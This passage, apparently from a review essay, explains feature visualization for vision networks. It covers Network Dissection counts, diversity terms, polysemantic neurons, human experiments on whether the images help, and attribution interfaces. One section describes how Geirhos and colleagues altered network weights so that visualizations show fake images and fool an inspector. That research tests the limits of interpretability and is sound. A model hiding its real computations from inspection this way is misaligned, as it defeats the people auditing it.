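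The layer-by-layer appendix to *Feature Visualization* shows a less orderly progression. Parts of objects appear as early as mixed4a, which has a channel for dog eyes. mixed4c, the layer the three researchers recommended to newcomers, has detectors for wheels, palm trees and dogs on leashes. Texture detectors appear as late as mixed4e, though by then the textures are those of things like bread and cauliflower. The progression breaks down in mixed5b, where most of the pictures are "nonsensical collages" and the neurons no longer seemed to stand for particularly meaningful ideas.

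There is a check on this account that doesn't depend on optimized images. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, compared neurons with photographs in which people had labelled 1,197 concepts, mostly pixel by pixel. For each neuron they marked the areas where its activation was in the top 0.5%, and measured how well those areas overlapped with each concept. A follow-up by Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, also counted the neurons that human raters could describe. The network was AlexNet, an older classifier with five convolutional layers, here trained to recognize places:

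| Type of description | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 36 | 45 | 44 | 19 | 12 |
| Texture | 19 | 53 | 64 | 72 | 23 |
| Part | 0 | 0 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| Object | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |
| All describable neurons | 57 of 96 | 126 of 256 | 247 of 384 | 258 of 384 | 194 of 256 |

The total also includes materials and scenes. As the essay describes, the mixture shifts from colours and textures towards objects, but the layers don't form a series of distinct stages. Texture neurons are most numerous in the fourth layer, and objects outnumber parts in every layer. This network learned scenes, which are full of objects, and that may have affected the counts.

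Finding a neuron that detects objects also doesn't prove that the network uses those objects to classify images. In influential later work, researchers argued that networks trained on ImageNet rely mainly on texture. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) tested this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* by removing one cue at a time. A conventionally trained ResNet50 kept 80% of its original accuracy when a filter smoothed away texture. It kept 83% when they cut the images into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces, but only 28% with a 6 × 6 grid, which breaks up the parts as well as the outline. People kept 76% with the 6 × 6 grid. These results fit a network full of detectors for eyes, wheels and snouts better than one whose upper layers recognize whole objects by their shape, although the experiment measured only the network's final answers, not its neurons.

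### What causes a neuron to fire

The people who described AlexNet's neurons worked from photographs, and a photograph of a dog's eye usually contains the rest of the dog. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert argued that optimization could solve this problem by separating what causes a neuron to fire from what merely accompanies the cause.

"Feature Visualization" shows four channels of mixed4a, each once with dataset examples and once with an optimized image. Each caption is a question about what the channel responds to: baseballs or stripes for unit 6, animal faces or just snouts for unit 240, clouds or fluffiness in general for unit 453, and buildings or the sky for unit 492.

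Feature visualization starts from noise and changes the image by following only the neuron's gradient. Olah and colleagues still relied on this in *Zoom In*, where they wrote that everything in the finished image was there because it made the neuron fire more.

That claim is slightly too strong, because decorrelated coordinates also brighten the neighbours of a pixel that matters to the neuron, so some of what a viewer sees comes from the statistics of photographs. The argument also establishes only that the pattern is enough to excite the neuron in an artificial image. Something else may excite it in ordinary photographs, and a viewer may misread the picture, so later researchers tested both possibilities experimentally.

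### More than one picture per neuron

Even if an optimized image shows a real cause of a neuron's activation, it may show only one of several. Photographs can reveal more of them, because a researcher can look at a range, from those that barely activate the neuron to those that activate it most. Optimization normally produces one extreme positive example, plus an extreme negative one if the researcher reverses the sign of the objective.

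Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, called the different kinds of image that excite one neuron its facets. The output neuron for "grocery store" has to respond to both rows of vegetables and a shopfront, and a single optimized image tends to jumble them. Nguyen and colleagues sorted the photographs for a neuron into ten clusters, averaged the 15 photographs nearest the centre of each cluster, and started a separate optimization from each average. *Understanding Intra-Class Knowledge Inside CNN* (2015) had also set out to show different styles within one class, such as two kinds of "pool table".

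Mordvintsev's alternative needs no photographs. The program optimizes several images together and adds a "diversity term" to the objective, which rewards them for being different. The version in the essay borrows from style transfer. For each image a, the program first calculates a Gram matrix, which records how strongly each pair of channels i and j fires at the same positions:

G_a[i, j] = Σ layer[x, y, i] · layer[x, y, j], summed over all x and y

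It then writes each matrix out as one long list, vec(G), and compares the lists for every pair of images:

C = − Σ_a Σ_{b≠a} vec(G_a) · vec(G_b) / (‖vec(G_a)‖ · ‖vec(G_b)‖)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between two lists. It equals 1 when the lists are proportional and 0 when they are perpendicular, so maximizing C along with the neuron's activation favors images that differ from one another.

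In a layer with just two channels, one for fur and one for eyes, an image of fur has the Gram matrix [[1, 0], [0, 0]]. Moving the fur to another corner does not change the matrix, because the sum runs over all positions, so shifting the same pattern around does not make two images less similar by this measure. An image of eyes alone has the matrix [[0, 0], [0, 1]], and its cosine with the fur image is 0. An image with fur and eyes in separate places has [[1, 0], [0, 1]], and its cosine with the fur image is 0.71. The diversity term therefore favours images that differ in content over images that differ only in layout.

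Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018), who developed a similar method at about the same time in *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, warned that a high average distance doesn't guarantee that the images cover everything the neuron responds to. The same problem can arise with the essay's sum of cosines over all pairs. Suppose a neuron responds equally well to a continuous range of images whose lists span an angle of 90°. Four images spaced evenly along the range have cosines that add up to about 3.6 over the six pairs. Two copies of each extreme add up to only 2, so the essay's term would rate the duplicates as more diverse.

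Cadena and colleagues instead rewarded the distance between the two most similar images in the set. They gave this reward the largest weight that kept the average activation above 90% of its maximum. In an early layer of the classifier VGG-19, this at least doubled the smallest distance between images, and for some neurons it increased it as much as 100-fold. Several runs from different random starts had not produced most of this variety.

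Unit 143 of mixed4a is the essay's main example of why diversity is useful. The ordinary optimized image contains two eyes and edges that curve only downwards, so it looks like the top of a dog's head. With the diversity term, some of the images have no eyes, and one has edges that curve upwards. The three researchers concluded that the neuron responds mostly to the texture of fur. They then checked dataset examples, which were broadly consistent with this conclusion. The examples included a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur, which suggests that the neuron can respond without the shape of a head.

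In higher layers, the images can differ in subject. Unit 9 of mixed5a responds to balls, and the diverse images show several types. Ideally, one image would show a football and another a tennis ball, but the diversity term may make the images differ in less natural ways. It can also add things unrelated to the neuron, such as eyes. Missing features are therefore more informative than added ones. For example, the eyeless images for unit 143 count against the dog-head reading, whereas an extra pair of eyes would have proved little. Clusters of photographs separate facets more naturally, but they depend on a particular dataset.

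### Cats, foxes and cars

Fur with and without eyes is still one idea, and so are the various balls. But the images made for unit 55 of mixed4e with the diversity term show cats, foxes and cars. *Feature Visualization* described this neuron as responding to two types of animal faces and to car bodies, and called such cases strange mixtures of ideas.

A neuron that seems to respond to two unrelated things might instead detect something they share that researchers have overlooked. Nguyen and colleagues faced this problem in 2016 with a neuron in AlexNet's sixth layer, whose visualization seemed to blend a turtle with a scuba diver. The photographs that activated it most strongly also included whales and sharks, so perhaps it simply detected "something underwater". They tried two other methods and still couldn't tell whether the neuron combined separate things or represented one abstract one.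 InceptionV1 has borderline cases too. A neuron in its mixed4e layer responds to both sombreros and satellite dishes, which at least look alike.

When Olah and colleagues returned to unit 55 in 2020, they listed cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs as the things it responds to. The visualizations contained a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, and they found no subtle feature that all of these shared. They called it a polysemantic neuron, and suspected that such neurons arise from superposition, in which a network spreads features over shared neurons. The 2017 list had included foxes but not cat legs, which suggests that a handful of images doesn't show everything that excites a neuron.

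In 2017 the three researchers concluded that neurons "are not necessarily the right semantic units for understanding neural nets". They did not estimate how many neurons were like unit 55. In the appendix, they said only that neurons with several unrelated concepts begin to appear in mixed4d.

This fits poorly with the edges-to-objects account, which describes each layer by what its individual neurons detect. If some neurons in the object layers respond to both cats and cars, "object detector" is the wrong name for them, even though the layer as a whole may well represent both objects.

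### Directions instead of neurons

If individual neurons aren't the right units, combinations of them might be. "Feature Visualization" describes neurons geometrically, as the basis vectors, or axes, of a layer's activation space. The question is then whether these axes are any more meaningful than other directions, which correspond to combinations of neurons.

Individual neurons may not be the right units to study. Rotating a layer's activation space so that every new axis mixes all the old neurons, then undoing the rotation before the next layer, does not change the network's outputs. But anyone who inspects the rotated space axis by axis finds a completely different set of "neurons".

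Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, compared single neurons with random directions in a layer's activation space by eye. For each neuron or direction, they picked the held-out images whose activations had the highest dot product with it. On handwritten digits, the top images for one random direction were twos with a loop at the lower left. The top photographs for random directions in AlexNet also had much in common. They concluded that there was no distinction between individual neurons and random combinations of neurons.

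Bau and colleagues counted how many different labelled concepts had a matching neuron among the 256 in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on places. A random rotation of the layer's representation reduced the count by 80%, and smaller rotations reduced it by less. Since a rotation leaves the network's abilities unchanged, training must have lined up some concepts with individual neurons, even though accurate classification doesn't require it.

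The two results are more compatible than their conclusions suggest. Szegedy and colleagues asked whether a viewer could see a resemblance among the top few images, an easy test to pass. Bau and colleagues required an overlap with a concept that someone had already labelled, and about a fifth of the matches remained even under that requirement. The second test is better for comparing neurons with random directions because it applies the same standard to both, though it misses any concept outside its set of labelled concepts.

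Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert wrote that, in their experience, random directions often seemed interpretable, but less often than neurons did. They gave no figures and hand-picked the essay's examples of random directions for being interpretable, so this is an informed impression rather than a measurement.

They also chose directions deliberately, by doing arithmetic on neurons. Maximizing the sum of a "black and white" neuron and a "mosaic" neuron produces a black and white mosaic. This resembles the well-known arithmetic on word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent words. To move gradually from one neuron to another, they maximized a weighted average of the two:

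(1 − t) · neuron₁ + t · neuron₂

with t rising from 0 to 1 along a row of images. A small extra term kept the activations in lower layers similar from one image to the next, and a partly shared parameterization helped to line up the contents. The short Google post on *Feature Visualization* has a row that runs from a neuron for artistic patterns to one for lizard eyes.

These blends are attractive, but they are weak evidence about what the network represents, because optimization will return an image for any pair of neurons, including pairs whose sum plays no role in later layers. The three researchers wrote that they had "almost no clue how to select meaningful directions" and did not know whether particularly meaningful directions existed. Finding such directions would not have been enough, because interpolation handles only a couple at a time. The layer mixed4c alone has 512 channels,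 and therefore 130,816 pairs, and a single photograph involves hundreds of directions at once.

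## Experiments on whether the images explain neurons

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert judged in 2017 what their images showed by looking at them. They did not measure whether other people could use the images to work out what a neuron responds to. Such a test is possible: show people the images, ask them to predict how the neuron will respond to new photographs, and count the correct answers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, defines the utility of an explanation in this way:

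utility = P(correct prediction | with explanation) − P(correct prediction | no explanation)

The second term is important because people can sometimes predict a neuron's response without any explanation.

### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, ran the first test of whether images explain neurons in the middle of a network. They used InceptionV1, a convolutional neural network (CNN). In each trial, a participant saw two photographs and had to pick the one that strongly excited a given channel over the one that excited it very little. The sides of the screen showed nine reference images that strongly excited the channel and nine that excited it very little. A participant who guessed would be right 50% of the time.

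Ten people took part in the main experiment. They chose correctly in 82% of trials when given reference images made by the 2017 method, and did little better than chance without any references. The synthetic images therefore raised accuracy by roughly 30 percentage points. But dataset examples, which Borowski and colleagues had included only as a baseline, raised it to 92%. Participants also gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster with dataset examples than with synthetic images, and were more often confident.

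A second experiment with 23 people gave the same ranking. When participants saw one exciting reference image, they scored 73% with a photograph and 64% with a synthetic image. With nine exciting and nine unexciting references, they scored 91% with photographs and 72% with synthetic images. Experts on neural networks did no better than laypeople. The first experiment also compared channels picked for being easy to interpret with randomly chosen ones and found only a small, non-significant difference. This is some evidence that the attractive examples in the essays are not exceptional, though ten participants are too few to rule out a modest effect.

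Photographs may have had an unfair advantage, since the participants had to make predictions about photographs. Borowski and colleagues replied that an explanation is meant to show how a network handles natural inputs. That is reasonable, but a person can do well in this task without knowing what the channel detects. Someone who has seen nine dogs on lawns will correctly choose a tenth, whether the channel responds to the dog or to the grass. Optimization was supposed to reveal this kind of distinction.

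### Covering part of a photograph

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, designed a task for which this distinction matters. They took a photograph that strongly excited a channel of InceptionV1 and made two copies, each with a 90 × 90 pixel square covered in a uniform colour. They placed the square where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to say which copy still excited the channel more. A person who knows that the channel responds to dogs' eyes should expect a square over the eyes to reduce the activation more than one over the lawn. Because both copies come from the same photograph, an overall resemblance to the reference images is much less helpful.

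Each of five groups of 50 online workers saw a different kind of reference:

- The group with no reference images was right in 60% of trials.
- The group with nine synthetic images was right in 67%.
- Three other groups saw dataset examples, a mixture of five dataset examples and four synthetic images, or photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch. They scored between 66% and 67%.

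The synthetic images raised accuracy by only seven percentage points, and photographs helped just as much. Simple rules that ignore these reference images were almost as accurate as participants who saw them. Always choosing the copy in which the main object is less hidden is correct 63% of the time, as is always choosing the copy whose square covers the more uniform area. The study's two first authors also took the test and scored only one to six points higher than the online workers.

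This may be partly because the task was too hard for any reference image to help much. Accuracy tended to be higher when the two squares had very different effects on the channel, and in many trials the difference was small. The margins of error were three to five points, so one kind of reference image could still have a slight advantage over another. Even so, if optimized images help people distinguish what causes a channel to respond from what merely appears alongside the cause, this experiment should have shown that benefit. The optimized images may well contain the cause, but participants did no better with them than with photographs.

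Zimmermann and colleagues also repeated the 2020 comparison with online workers and some of the same channels. Photographs again did better than feature visualizations, so the earlier result did not depend on the laboratory setting.

### Other networks and harder questions

Both studies used InceptionV1, the network for which Olah's group had developed its visualization method. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) again asked people to choose between two photographs, this time for units from nine networks, including InceptionV1. More than 1,900 online workers gave over 130,000 responses about 767 units, and 76,000 of those responses passed all quality checks. About 30 people judged each unit.

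Participants scored around 80% for every network when they saw dataset examples. They did worse with synthetic images for all seven networks that had them. The two vision transformers had no synthetic images because there was no generally accepted way to make them. The newer networks were no easier to understand than InceptionV1, despite being larger or trained on more data.

Among the networks with synthetic images, a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples did significantly better than all others except InceptionV1. This fits the earlier finding that such training reduces the noise in the images. InceptionV1's neurons may be easier to understand, or years of tuning may have fitted the method for making the images to that network. Zimmermann and colleagues adjusted the number of steps and the strength of the diversity term for each network to make the comparison fairer, but they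 could not revisit every design choice.

Another experiment by Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel gave more worrying results. In earlier trials, the two photographs had come from the extremes of a unit's responses. For two networks, the researchers instead chose slightly less extreme photographs, at about the 99th percentile of activation. Accuracy with synthetic images fell close to chance, and accuracy with dataset examples also dropped sharply. A photograph at the 99th percentile still excites the unit more than almost all others do, so the reference images showed little about the unit's behaviour beyond its strongest responses. This limitation applies to dataset examples too, at least when they come only from the top of the ranking.

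### Automated scores and recent studies

Testing every unit of InceptionV1 in this way would have cost about $25,000, so researchers looked for a substitute for human participants. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) describes a program that compares each photograph with the most similar of nine references. The program uses dataset examples as references because people had consistently done worse with synthetic images.

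A year later, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, introduced a more refined score. For each of the two photographs, their program calculates Δ, its average similarity to the exciting references minus its average similarity to the unexciting ones. The estimated probability of a correct choice is then

p = σ(α · (Δ₊ − Δ₋))

where Δ₊ belongs to the photograph that excites the unit, Δ₋ to the other one, and σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The constant α sets how confident the program is, and they fitted it to a small part of the human data. Averaged over 20 trials, the score had a correlation of 0.80 with human accuracy for individual units. Noise in the human data would have limited even a perfect score to about 0.82. The program also picked out units it predicted to be especially easy or hard, and 236 new participants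 confirmed the predictions.

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel applied the score to more than 70 million units in 835 networks and found that more accurate classifiers tended to have less interpretable units. They used dataset examples, so the result is about neurons rather than feature visualization. The program measures how alike the images look and uses no information about what the neuron computes. Since the method still works, people may have relied on much the same kind of matching to do the task.

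Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found another shortcut. They kept the unexciting references but replaced the exciting ones with photographs from the middle of each unit's ranking, which should be almost useless. Guessing would have scored 50%, but participants scored 60.0% for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer. Participants could use the unexciting references to eliminate the wrong answer. If those references show corn, for example, the photograph of corn is probably not the one to choose. The older accuracies therefore overstate how well people understood the units. The 2020 ranking does not depend on this shortcut, because photographs also beat synthetic images when participants saw a single exciting reference and no unexciting ones.

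Colin and colleagues replaced the two-way choice with tasks that can't be solved by elimination. Some participants clicked where they expected a feature to appear in a new photograph, and others described the feature in words. The features came from sparse autoencoders trained on six vision transformers, and 377 people passed the quality checks. On a scale where 50 is chance, the median click scored 86 for a conventionally trained transformer and 71 for DINOv2, which learns without labels. Yet the people who wrote descriptions were most confident about DINOv2's features, so confidence that one understands a feature is poor evidence of understanding it. Everyone saw a synthetic MACO image with nine photographs and maps of where the feature was active, so the experiment can't isolate what the synthetic image contributed.

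Görgün and colleagues tested synthetic images alone in a choice task with 42 people and nine inner neurons of a ResNet50. Participants were right in 95% of trials with VITAL images, 89% with MACO images and 87% with images made by the 2017 recipe. These figures suggest that image quality matters, though the sample of neurons is small. In a separate survey, 58 people rated how well images of inner neurons matched the photographs that most strongly activated those neurons. VITAL did much better than MACO, but this test favors VITAL because it fits its images to such photographs. Görgün and colleagues did not compare the methods with dataset examples, so the question from 2020 remains unanswered for the newest images.

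Other researchers now work without synthetic images. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), the researchers and 16 non-experts rated neurons and sparse-autoencoder features from photographs, shown with the most strongly activating patch and class. They rated the features as more interpretable than the neurons.

### Networks altered to show false images

In all these experiments, no one had manipulated the neuron's image. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, found two ways to change the image without changing how the neuron responds to photographs.

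The first uses a small added circuit. Suppose that unit F responds to feathers and unit D to donuts. A separate classifier, E, gives 1 for a photograph and 0 for an image produced during feature visualization. The two are easy to tell apart at every step, because the optimization starts from noise and never arrives at anything like a photograph. With a very large constant k, the new unit A works like this:

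B = max(0, D − k · E)

C = max(0, F − k · (1 − E))

A = max(0, B + C)

Geirhos and colleagues added a circuit to a network that made a unit respond to feathers in photographs but produce a donut in feature visualization. The circuit detects which kind of input it is receiving. For a photograph, it suppresses the signal from a donut detector, so the unit responds to feathers. During feature visualization, it suppresses the feather signal instead, so the gradient comes only from the donut detector and the finished image shows a donut. They did this to every unit in the last layer of InceptionV1, and could assign the visualizations to units in any order or make them show the Mona Lisa. The network's ImageNet accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

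The second method doesn't need a classifier. Optimized images usually excite a unit far more strongly than any photograph does. In a middle layer of a ResNet-50, Geirhos and colleagues added a term to each unit that stays at zero for the activations photographs produce and becomes active above that range. Once the optimization pushes a unit past the range, the term determines the image. All 512 units in the layer ended up with nearly the same image, and accuracy did not change.

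Both methods require access to the network's weights, and nobody had altered the networks in the *Distill* essays. The danger is to an outside inspector who must rely on a network that someone else supplied. For everyone else, the result shows only that a network can respond to optimized images through a mechanism that plays no part in its response to photographs.

### How an ordinary network processes the images

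Geirhos and colleagues then looked for signs of such a difference in an unaltered InceptionV1. They used the units for the 1,000 classes because it is clear what each should detect. They argued that if the image made for "cat" shows the features the network uses to recognize cats, it should activate roughly the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do.

To test this, they measured how strongly a layer's activations correlated between pairs of images. On their scale, 1 is the typical similarity between two photographs of the same class, and 0 is the typical similarity between photographs of different classes. Through the first two-thirds of the network, the optimized images scored about 0, so the image for "cat" was no more similar to a photograph of a cat than a photograph of a pizza was. Similarity rose only in the last third.

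Some difference in the early layers is expected, because an optimized image repeats its pattern all over the frame, has strange colours and lacks an ordinary background. Geirhos and colleagues accepted that low-level features might differ, but objected that the mismatch extended into layers that the 2017 essay had described as detecting parts of objects. This is good evidence against using the optimized image for a class to explain how the network recognizes that class in photographs. Geirhos and colleagues tested only class units, so their result is weaker evidence about detectors in the middle of the network, which have fewer layers before them and may need only a simple pattern.

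### Two neurons with the same image

Geirhos and colleagues also asked whether a better optimizer could solve the problem. Their proof assumes a perfect optimizer, which takes a unit f with activations between 0 and 1 and finds the image x_max that excites it most, the image x_min that excites it least, and the activation for each. The user then tries to predict f(x) for any other image x.

One can always guess the midpoint between the highest and lowest activation, f_max and f_min. The error is then never more than

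(f_max − f_min) / 2

This guess ignores what the images show. Geirhos and colleagues proved that no rule for reading the images can guarantee a smaller error. For any rule and any unit, there is another unit with exactly the same pair of images and activations on which the rule's largest error is at least as big as the guess's. The user cannot even be sure of telling from the images whether f(x) is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Both results hold even if the user knows that the unit belongs to a neural network, that it is piecewise linear, or that it never decreases as the inputs increase.

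A unit that simply adds up two pixels shows why. Let the pixels a and b range from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and compare

f(a, b) = 0.9a + 0.1b

g(a, b) = 0.1a + 0.9b

Both units reach their maximum of 1 when both pixels are white and their minimum of 0 when both are black, so they have identical visualizations. But if a is white and b is black, f gives 0.9 and g gives 0.1. The optimized image shows which way to change each pixel, but not how much each pixel affects the output.

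The theorem rules out a guarantee for every possible input, including images nobody would ever show the network. It does not establish how often visualizations mislead people about neurons in trained networks. Dataset examples would fail the same standard, since two unrestricted functions can agree on any finite set of photographs and differ everywhere else. Yet the participants in 2020 predicted correctly in 92% of trials with such examples. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether the images are useful in practice.

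### Dataset examples and sufficient causes

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert had already written in 2017 that "by itself, feature visualization will never give a completely satisfactory understanding", and the group recommended using the images together with dataset examples. The higher scores for photographs are therefore not a good reason to discard the images, since researchers can use both.

Comparing visualizations with dataset examples also offers some protection against false images. In the altered InceptionV1, the photographs that most strongly activate unit A would show feathers while its visualization showed a donut, and the mismatch would alert an inspector. But dataset examples can be manipulated too, as Geirhos and colleagues pointed out and Nanfack and colleagues showed in 2024, so someone determined to deceive might get past both checks.

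The recommendation to combine photographs with synthetic images is a weaker answer to the occlusion experiment, which tested it directly. People who saw both did no better than those who saw only one kind. They had only a few seconds per trial, though, whereas a researcher can study a neuron for hours, vary the images and check each guess. The experiments measured what people learn from a brief look, which is closer to how a reader uses the images in an essay than to how Olah's group used them in research.

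The other reply is that an optimized image at least contains something sufficient to activate the neuron. This is true whatever route the signal takes through earlier layers, so the objection that the network processes photographs differently does not affect it. The impossibility proof does not affect it either, because that proof concerns all the other inputs.

The claim is modest, however. It also holds in the altered network, where the donut excites unit A even though donuts in photographs have no effect on it. The claim also doesn't identify which part of the image is responsible, which the viewers in the occlusion experiment needed to know.

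Researchers should also check that the image excites the neuron strongly. Görgün and colleagues measured this for 90 inner neurons of a ResNet50. On average, images from the 2017 recipe and MACO images both excited the neurons less than the 50 most exciting photographs did. Geirhos and colleagues exploited a large gap in the opposite direction in the same type of network, so how strongly the images excite neurons evidently depends on the settings.

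Geirhos and colleagues concluded that feature visualization is suitable for exploring a network but not for confirming a hypothesis about it. Olah's group had already used other evidence for some neurons, most thoroughly for the curve detectors in *Zoom In*, where feature visualization was one of seven arguments that the neurons detect curves.

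## The Building Blocks of Interpretability (2018): visualization combined with attribution

Even a perfectly reliable picture of what excites a neuron doesn't show what the network does with that neuron. When Olah and Satyanarayan announced *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* in March 2018, they said this was the important thing missing from the previous year's work.

"The Building Blocks of Interpretability" combined feature visualization with attribution and added a mathematical method for sorting thousands of neurons into a handful of groups. One of its main examples was a photograph of a puppy and a kitten, for which both "Labrador retriever" and "tiger cat" were reasonable labels. Readers could move a pointer over the photograph to see what the network detected at each place and how those detections affected the score for each label.

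### From channel numbers to pictures

The layer mixed4d produces an activation vector with 528 entries at a position over the puppy's ear. The raw vector shows only how strongly each numbered channel fired. A semantic dictionary replaces each number with the feature visualization of that channel and sorts the channels by activation. Many of the resulting pictures resemble familiar things, such as a floppy ear, a dog's snout or fur.

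*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* argues that words, though easier to read than pictures, lose too much. InceptionV1 has several floppy-ear detectors, which seem to differ in the droop and length of the ear and in what surrounds it. Some things are easy to recognize but hard to name, like the column of shimmering light where the sun hits rippling water. The network may also have learned features for which people have no concept. But the dictionary of pictures works only if a channel means roughly the same thing in every photograph. A polysemantic neuron that responds to both cats and cars would show the same icon for both.

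A semantic dictionary covers one position at a time. To show a whole layer, Olah's group made activation grids. For each of the 196 positions in mixed4d, a program takes the activation vector v and optimizes a small image x to maximize

h(x) · v

where h(x) is the layer's activation vector for the new image. It then places the 196 images where their vectors came from. In early layers the resulting mosaic consists of edges, and in later ones it shows ears, snouts, heads and legs.

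If the program optimizes each image separately, one cell may show a snout facing left and the next a snout facing right. *Activation Grids*, a code notebook released with the essay, avoids this with a partly shared parameterization, in which cells with similar activation vectors draw on six shared images in similar amounts. A grid of equal-sized cells also does not show how strongly the layer responded, since the activation vectors v and 2v produce the same picture. The essay's version therefore makes cells larger when their activation vectors have greater magnitude.

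### How much each detection counts

Olah's group estimated the influence of a neuron with a linear approximation. If a is the neuron's activation, its attribution to class k is

attribution = a · ∂logit[k]/∂a

The gradient gives the change in the logit for each small unit of extra activation, and multiplying by a extends that rate all the way down to zero. Take three invented channels at one position over the puppy's head:

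| Channel | Activation | Gradient of the Labrador logit | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floppy ear | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Short fur | 6 | 0.05 | 0.3 |
| Pointed ear | 2 | −0.4 | −0.8 |

The fur channel fires most strongly, so a semantic dictionary alone would put it first, but it barely affects the Labrador logit because many other classes have fur too. By this estimate, the pointed-ear channel lowers the logit, and silencing it would raise the logit by 0.8.

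The three attributions add up to 1.5. This is the spatial attribution of this position, calculated as the dot product of its activation vector with the gradient. Repeating this at every position gives a heatmap of the layer. Saliency maps, the usual heatmaps of this kind, mark the pixels that mattered for one class. Olah's group objected that a single pixel means little apart from its neighbours, and that it makes more sense to ask whether the floppy ear at some position mattered than whether one pixel's colour did. They also calculated attributions to all 1,000 classes at once and compressed them into colours, so that areas supporting different classes would look different.

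Adding over positions instead of channels gives channel attribution, the contribution of one detector across the whole photograph. The essay's opening figure uses it to compare "Labrador retriever" with "tiger cat", showing channels of mixed4d that influenced the two scores, each as a picture with its net evidence. Both kinds of sum can hide a lot because positive and negative contributions cancel. For example, a channel that adds 2 to the logit in one place and subtracts 2 in another has a channel attribution of zero.

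The formula also works when the output is the activation of a later channel, such as the floppy-ear detector, rather than a logit. It then estimates how much an earlier channel contributed to that detector. In the essay's diagrams, a reader could click on a channel to see which channels in the layer below had contributed most to it and which later channels it had supported most. Each of these estimates applies to a single photograph. The activation atlas of the following year averaged them over many images.

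Spatial attribution needed a repair first, because the strided max pooling in InceptionV1 fills the gradient with noise. In a pooling window with activations 4, 3, 2 and 1, an incoming gradient of 1 normally goes entirely to the largest:

(1, 0, 0, 0)

A close runner-up gets no credit, even though a slight change in the photograph could make it the winner. Olah's group shared out the gradient in proportion to activation:

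(0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1)

They also cancelled the checkerboard patterns, which makes the map smoother, but it is no longer based on the network's true gradient. In this window, activation times the true gradient adds up to 4, the value the pooling step passed on, whereas the smoothed version adds up to 3.

### Thousands of neurons in six groups

Counting every position separately, mixed4d has 103,488 neurons, far too many to inspect. Many of them fire together, though, so a few groups can stand in for most of the layer's activity. To find them, one writes the activations as a table A with a row for each position and a column for each channel, and looks for two smaller tables whose product is close to it:

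A ≈ U · V

Each row of V describes a group as a mixture of channels, and the matching column of U shows how strongly that group is present at each position. Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) allows no negative entries in either table, so groups can only add activity, not cancel each other's. Olah and his colleagues found that this fits the photograph less efficiently but gives groups that seem more independent and meaningful.

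A table with three positions and three channels (floppy ear, snout and whiskers) shows the procedure:

A = [[4, 2, 0], [2, 2, 0], [0, 0, 3]]

With two groups, the closest fit is

U = [[2.34, 0], [1.45, 0], [0, 3]]

V = [[1.62, 1, 0], [0, 0, 1]]

The first group is "dog" and covers the first two positions, and the second is "cat" and covers the third. Multiplying the tables gives

U · V ≈ [[3.79, 2.34, 0], [2.34, 1.45, 0], [0, 0, 3]]

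The snout value at the second position has dropped from 2 to 1.45 because the proportions within a group are fixed. The "dog" group always contains 1.62 parts ear to one part snout, so the values at a position with a different ratio shift towards that one.

Six groups reduce the real layer's 103,488 activations to 4,344 numbers. Each group has a map of where it is active and a direction in activation space, so it can be visualized as a feature and its effect on the output can be attributed. In the photograph of the puppy and the kitten, the six groups contribute about 3.7, 3.8, −1.2, 0.7, −0.5 and −2.1 to the Labrador logit. They contribute about −0.5, −0.3, −2.0, 0.7, 1.2 and 0.8 to the tiger cat logit. The first two groups raise the Labrador logit and lower the tiger cat logit, the last two do the opposite, and the third lowers both.

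The groups apply to only one photograph, because both tables are fitted to it. In a picture of a dog seen from behind, ears appear without a snout, so the "dog" recipe no longer fits. Six groups fitted to a puppy and a kitten may describe a fireboat poorly. Each new photograph needs its own factorization, and its first group may not correspond to the first group here.

The groups also depend on which table is factorized. Using the activations emphasizes what the network detected, using the gradients emphasizes what would change its answer, and using the attributions emphasizes what caused its current answer. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* also describes a way to make the groups of one layer compatible with those of the next, though Olah's group expected a better method to replace it. The general approach lasted longer than these particular groups, and *A Holistic Approach to Unifying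 Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (2023) treats it and related methods as forms of dictionary learning, in which V is a dictionary of concepts and U gives the amount of each concept present.

### A grammar of interfaces

Olah's group described the common structure of the essay's diagrams as a grammar. An interface consists of elements, each of which displays content, such as activations or attributions, in a style, such as feature visualizations or a heatmap. The content belongs to one or more layers, divided into neurons, positions, channels or groups, and an operation may filter it or carry it to another layer. In this grammar, a semantic dictionary shows the activations of a layer's neurons as feature visualizations.

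The grammar was meant to help find combinations that nobody had tried. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang had worked out how to estimate which training examples most influenced a model's answer. Adding training examples to the grammar suggests the narrower question of which training photographs made the floppy-ear detectors raise the Labrador score.

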